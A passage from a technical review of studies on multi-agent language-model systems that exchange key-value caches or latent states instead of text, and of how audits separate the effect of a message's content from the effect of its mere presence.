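A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for the token, called a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer matches it against the keys of earlier tokens and mixes in the corresponding values. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache is therefore a record of everything the model has processed and generated, and another model can receive it without receiving any text.

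*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system built on this idea. In one version, four copies of one model work on a question in turn, with different instructions for the planner, critic, refiner and solver. Only the solver writes text. Each of the others takes its last layer's output, which it would normally use to choose a word, and feeds that back in as its next input. After a set number of steps, the system places the agent's whole cache in front of the next agent's. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6 per cent higher accuracy than single models and teams that exchange text.

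*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works between different models. Both models read the same question, and a small trained network converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's. The two models' weights stay fixed. Average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent higher than that of the individual models. A survey, *Beyond tokens* (2026), calls both channels "maximally informative", but this describes the information they can carry, which receivers may not use.

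### Why accuracy can rise without communication

In both systems the receiver sees the question, so it can often find the answer without a message. A message may also help for reasons unrelated to its content, such as by changing the prompt. Fu and colleagues had a model read worked examples before a question, then deleted the entries for the examples from its cache. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent when the model read only the question. The examples were about other questions, but reading them changed how the model stored the question it had to answer.

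Extra computation can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their first answers without receiving any message. In cases where the agent was wrong and its partner was right, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters corrected 6.9 per cent of its answers on medical questions and 14.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Comparing only the accuracy before and after communication would credit such corrections to the partner.

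Silence may be unfamiliar to a robot that evolved with a constant signal. In LatentMAS, the message is the unfamiliar input, because nobody trained the models to receive caches from other agents. Without a message, the receiver is an ordinary language model in its usual condition. Training a new receiver without the channel would produce the same model, so blocking the channel measures both dependence on it and the advantage of having it. Because the message is unfamiliar, its mere presence could also do harm.

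### Four messages for the same receiver

Zhang and Emu released their audit of LatentMAS in July 2026. The receiver gets no message, a message about another question from the same test set, a message it generates itself, or the sender's real message. These four settings support most of the audit's five measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message with whether the sender's own answer is right |
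| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with none |
| Causal influence | The receiver's predictions with the real message and with another question's |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the real message and with another question's |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the real message and with a self-generated one |

The content-attributable gain is the content effect defined earlier, and the total is that plus the presence effect. Zhang and Emu tested Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters (4B and 8B) on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH-500 (competition math problems), and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The effects below are in percentage points.

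| Task and model | Questions × runs | Total | Presence | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, a test that only removed the message would have shown almost no effect in the 4B model. But a message about another problem lowered the model's accuracy by about six points, and the right message recovered most of the loss. The 95 per cent intervals for both changes exclude zero. In the 8B model, the message about another problem raised accuracy, and the right message lowered it again by 2.29 points. That drop is fewer than three answers out of 120, which is too few to show that the right content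 does harm.

On MATH-500, the real message raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15 points, but a message about a different problem produced more than half of this gain. The interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the content probably helped, but it is uncertain by how much. For the 8B model, the same interval includes zero.

It is unclear why a message about the wrong problem should help with mathematics. The message may shorten the receiver's reasoning. Zhang and Emu limited output to 2,048 tokens, so a receiver that reached its answer sooner would run out of space less often and score higher even if it reasoned no better. Counting the replies that reached the limit in each setting would test this.

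The measures based on predictions did not track accuracy. Zhang and Emu compared the receiver's probabilities for its first token, which sometimes changed greatly on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge without any gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the first token hardly changed. A model that reasons at length may begin similarly regardless of the message, so a first-token comparison can miss an effect that appears later.

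### Does the receiver need a second agent?

The real message can beat another question's message simply because it is about the right question, so the test of a second agent's value is the comparison with the self-generated message. Zhang and Emu's figures imply the following changes in accuracy compared with no message:

| Task and model | Another question's message | Self-generated message | Sender's real message |
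|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | −6.17 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| MATH-500, 4B | +8.33 | +8.33 | +15.00 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +8.13 | 0.00 | +10.00 |

On GSM8K, the receiver scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, and the interval for the difference includes zero. The content was useful, but there is no evidence that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, the 4B model scored 6.67 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, but this interval also includes zero.

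The clearest evidence that a second agent helps comes from the 8B model on MATH-500, which scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with a self-generated one (interval 2.50 to 20.00). Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. However, the model also scored about 8 points higher with the sender's message about a different problem than with the self-generated one. Most of the second agent's apparent value was therefore unrelated to the problem being solved. In LatentMAS the agents have the same weights and see the same question, so the most likely source is the sender's different instructions. A self-generated message is a fair test of the second agent only if it differs from the sender's message solely in which agent produced it.

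### The same channel with larger samples

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (*When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, 2026) tested LatentMAS with 500 questions and five runs per condition. Like Zhang and Emu, they replaced the cache with one from another question, but they used a cache filled with zeros where Zhang and Emu sent no message. The presence effects below, calculated from their scores, are therefore only roughly comparable between the two studies.

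| Task and model | Content, Zhang and Emu | Content, Cheng and colleagues (90% interval) | Presence, Zhang and Emu | Presence, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | +5.17 | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) | −6.17 | −2.76 |
| GSM8K, 8B | −2.29 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) | +3.96 | +0.72 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | +2.34 | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) | −2.97 | −7.68 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | +1.56 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) | −1.56 | +0.72 |

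The larger study supports the most surprising result of the smaller one. In the 4B model on GSM8K, the total effect is again small because a harmful presence effect offsets a helpful content effect, though both are weaker than in the smaller study. The negative content effect in the 8B model does not recur. Zhang and Emu could not show equivalence within one point from their data, but Cheng and colleagues established it within 2.8 points for every Qwen3 model and task they tested. They chose that margin in advance because it was the average gain over text that the designers of LatentMAS claimed.

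Their results on medical questions show again that zeroing a channel can mislead. Zeroing the cache lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 14.7 points, while substituting a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4 points. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but which question it came from hardly mattered.

The channel can carry information that the receiver lacks. In another test, the sender read four invented pairings of names and code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. The 8B model was right every time with the real cache and about 24 per cent of the time with a cache from a list that could not answer the question. With a cache from another example, it was right only about 11 per cent of the time, and about 64 per cent of its answers matched what that other cache implied. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) supports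 the same conclusion with a gentler intervention, in which changing one private fact known to a 4B sender shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 points.

However, a receiver's need for information does not guarantee that the channel's content will improve performance. When Cheng and colleagues tested Cache-to-Cache on the same task, the real cache did no better than one from another example. KVComm, which passes the cache from only some layers, showed a content effect of about 9 points, compared with 89 for LatentMAS.

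### Messages that a receiver can skip

In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied when a receiver can answer without waiting for a helper's message. The helper either writes background knowledge as text, without answering the question, or shares its cache through Cache-to-Cache. The receiver first processes the question alone and skips the message if its confidence is high enough. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that, with high probability, at most 5 per cent of the answers given without the message would have been different with it. Setting the threshold requires no answer key, because they only compare answers with and without the message.

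Before testing the method, the study examined a common argument for having several sources of answers. The argument relies on an oracle, an imaginary judge who knows the right answers and picks a correct response to each question if there is one. The oracle chooses between the receiver's answer on its own, its answer with text and its answer with the helper's cache. In the largest pair, a 7B helper and an 8B receiver, the receiver alone got 617 of 742 elementary science questions right, and the oracle got 670. The gain of 53 seems to show that messages supply knowledge the receiver lacks.

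But almost any disturbance raises an oracle's accuracy. Suppose a receiver gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and a meaningless input replaces 30 of its answers at random with one of the other options. On average, 18 of those answers were right and are now wrong, while 12 were wrong and 4 of them are now right. The receiver's accuracy falls by 14 points, but the oracle's rises by 4 because it keeps the 18 original right answers and adds the 4 new ones.

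Li and colleagues therefore built a control from two inputs that contain nothing specific to the answer: the same question with its options rotated by one place, and the question with a helper's text about a different question. An input that changes more answers gives an oracle more chances to gain, so they drew questions at random and swapped in answers from the control inputs until the control had changed as many answers as the real messages (text alone, the cache alone and both together). They repeated the draw 1,000 times.

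Across seven combinations of model pair and test, the control reproduced a median of 76 per cent of the oracle's gain over the receiver alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 68 to 89. Li and colleagues also matched the changes separately for questions the receiver had got right and those it had got wrong, because only changes to wrong answers can add to the oracle's gain. This raised the median to 85 per cent, with an interval from 73 to 94.

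These ratios are descriptive and do not show that content accounts for the remaining 24 per cent, because the real messages and the control change answers to different questions. Content could be responsible for every correction that the real messages make, even though shuffling the options produces three-quarters as many corrections on other questions.

The control also draws on the receiver's own knowledge, so it is not pure noise. If the largest pair's receiver had replaced its wrong answers on the elementary science test at random, about a third of the new answers would have been right, but in the control 69 per cent were. When a disturbance makes a receiver abandon a wrong answer, the receiver often switches to its second choice, which may well be correct. The control therefore partly resembles a self-generated message.

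Text still did better than the control in some cases. On the same test, it changed 54 of the largest pair's wrong answers, and 46 became right. The control would have corrected 0.69 × 54, or about 37, which is 81 per cent as many (interval 70 to 92). When Li and colleagues matched only the total number of changes, text clearly beat the control in five of the seven combinations: all three pairs on elementary science, and the largest pair on the other two tests. When they matched changes to right and wrong answers separately, text clearly beat the control in only two of the six combinations that allowed a full comparison, the smallest and largest pairs on elementary science.

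The cache did less well, clearly beating the control only in the smallest pair. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering 14 subjects, the control gained significantly more than the cache in the largest pair.

One of the control inputs is a message about another question, which also allows a more direct test of content. On elementary science, the largest pair's receiver got 617 questions right alone, 624 with the text for another question and 645 with the text for the question being asked. Of the 28 additional correct answers, 7 are therefore due to the presence of a message and 21 to its content. In one of the seven combinations, the smallest pair on ARC-Challenge, the receiver did slightly better with the wrong text than with the right one.

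An oracle also doesn't account for the right answers that a message turns wrong. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, a 4B model answering medical questions corrected 80 per cent of its wrong answers when it received the full reasoning of a partner that was right. When the partner was wrong, the model changed 58 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was an estimated 70.9 per cent, barely above the 70.3 per cent it reached when it revised its answers without a message.

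In four tests on new questions where text raised accuracy, the receivers skipped 59 to 80 per cent of messages and kept an estimated 76 to 95 per cent of the gain. The largest gain, 8.1 points, came when the helper could see a relevant scientific fact that the receiver could not. By contrast, every cache channel that the method allowed receivers to skip gave lower accuracy than the receiver alone. Messages can be safe to skip because they rarely change the answer, which does not show that sending them improves accuracy.

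### Agents that revise their answers together

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with an answer made up of blanks and repeatedly revise the whole of it instead of writing one word after another. In their system, a sender compresses its intermediate state into four lists of 128 numbers, which enter the receiver while it is still revising. They trained the parts that write and read these messages but left the models unchanged.

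Each agent has information that the other lacks. In the first task, the agents have to combine a chain of facts divided between them. In the second, one agent knows which entry of a table is needed and the other has the table, so the first has to send a request and the second has to reply. The third uses QASC, a set of eight-option science questions that each require combining two facts, and each agent gets one of them. The researchers compared real messages with permuted ones, taken from other examples.

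| Accuracy (%) | No message | Real message | Permuted message | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | +63.6 |
| Request and reply | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | +100.0 |
| Science questions | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | +34.0 |

The interval for the content effect is 61.5 to 65.8 points on the chain of facts and 30.7 to 37.2 on the science questions. On the chain of facts, Gazzaev and colleagues also tried replacing real messages with zeros, random values with the same average and spread, and messages from the receiver itself. All three left accuracy near chance. The self-generated message failed because the receiver cannot supply a fact it has never seen. This result makes a much clearer case for a second agent than Zhang and Emu's tests, in which both agents saw the whole question.

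The most convincing intervention replaced a fact known to the sender with a different one. On the first task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of examples, and in 72.9 per cent it chose the answer that the new fact implied. On the request-and-reply task, it always chose the implied answer. Extra computation could not steer the receiver to the answer implied by the new fact.

The content effect on the science questions is harder to interpret. Real messages raised accuracy by 8.2 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 10.7, so most of the 34-point effect comes from the harm done by permuted messages. Gazzaev and colleagues took the permuted messages from questions with a different correct option, so a receiver that followed them would usually be wrong, as with the message that always named the opposite door. They had also trained the sender's messages to preserve the label of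 the correct option. A message may therefore convey the sender's guess at the answer rather than its fact, and the receiver may treat that guess as a vote. Testing permuted messages from questions with the same correct option would help to show whether the receiver relies on the fact or the guess.

Accuracy also depended on when the agents exchanged messages. On the science questions, a single exchange just before the decision gave 87.8 per cent accuracy, 7 points more than four exchanges during revision. In the request-and-reply task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8 per cent, because the agent with the table received the request too late to look up the entry. Testing a channel with only one exchange schedule can therefore underestimate how well it would work with a different schedule.

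### What the three designs can establish

Zhang and Emu's design can show whether message content changes accuracy and whether the receiver could have produced equally useful content alone. Because the agents share a question, a small effect of content may mean either that the messages carry little useful information or that the receiver needs little help. Giving the sender private facts, as Gazzaev and colleagues did, distinguishes these possibilities. But success with private facts does not show that a channel contributes to performance on ordinary tasks, where both agents can usually see everything.

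The matched control of Li and colleagues answers the narrower question of whether there are more corrections than would be expected from changed answers alone. It cannot attribute any particular correction to the content of the messages. It is useful because it keeps researchers from treating an oracle's gain as evidence of communication, a mistake that replacing messages in a single channel would not reveal.

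Small samples limit the first study most. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, the 10-point effect is a net change of four answers in a single run. In the study of skippable messages, the ARC-Challenge comparison for the largest pair is based on an oracle gain of 12 questions. Gazzaev and colleagues used 1,000 science questions, but their intervals come from resampling questions and don't include the variation that retraining the message system might produce.

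The range of models is also narrow. Zhang and Emu used only Qwen3 models, and Li and colleagues compared real messages with their control only in Qwen pairs, although they tested skipping with other families. Even the smaller diffusion model is a converted Qwen3 model. Results from one family may not carry over to another. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the cache with zeros on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 90.8 to 92.0 per cent for the 4B Qwen3 model but fell from 79.2 to about 1 per cent for Mistral-Nemo-12B.
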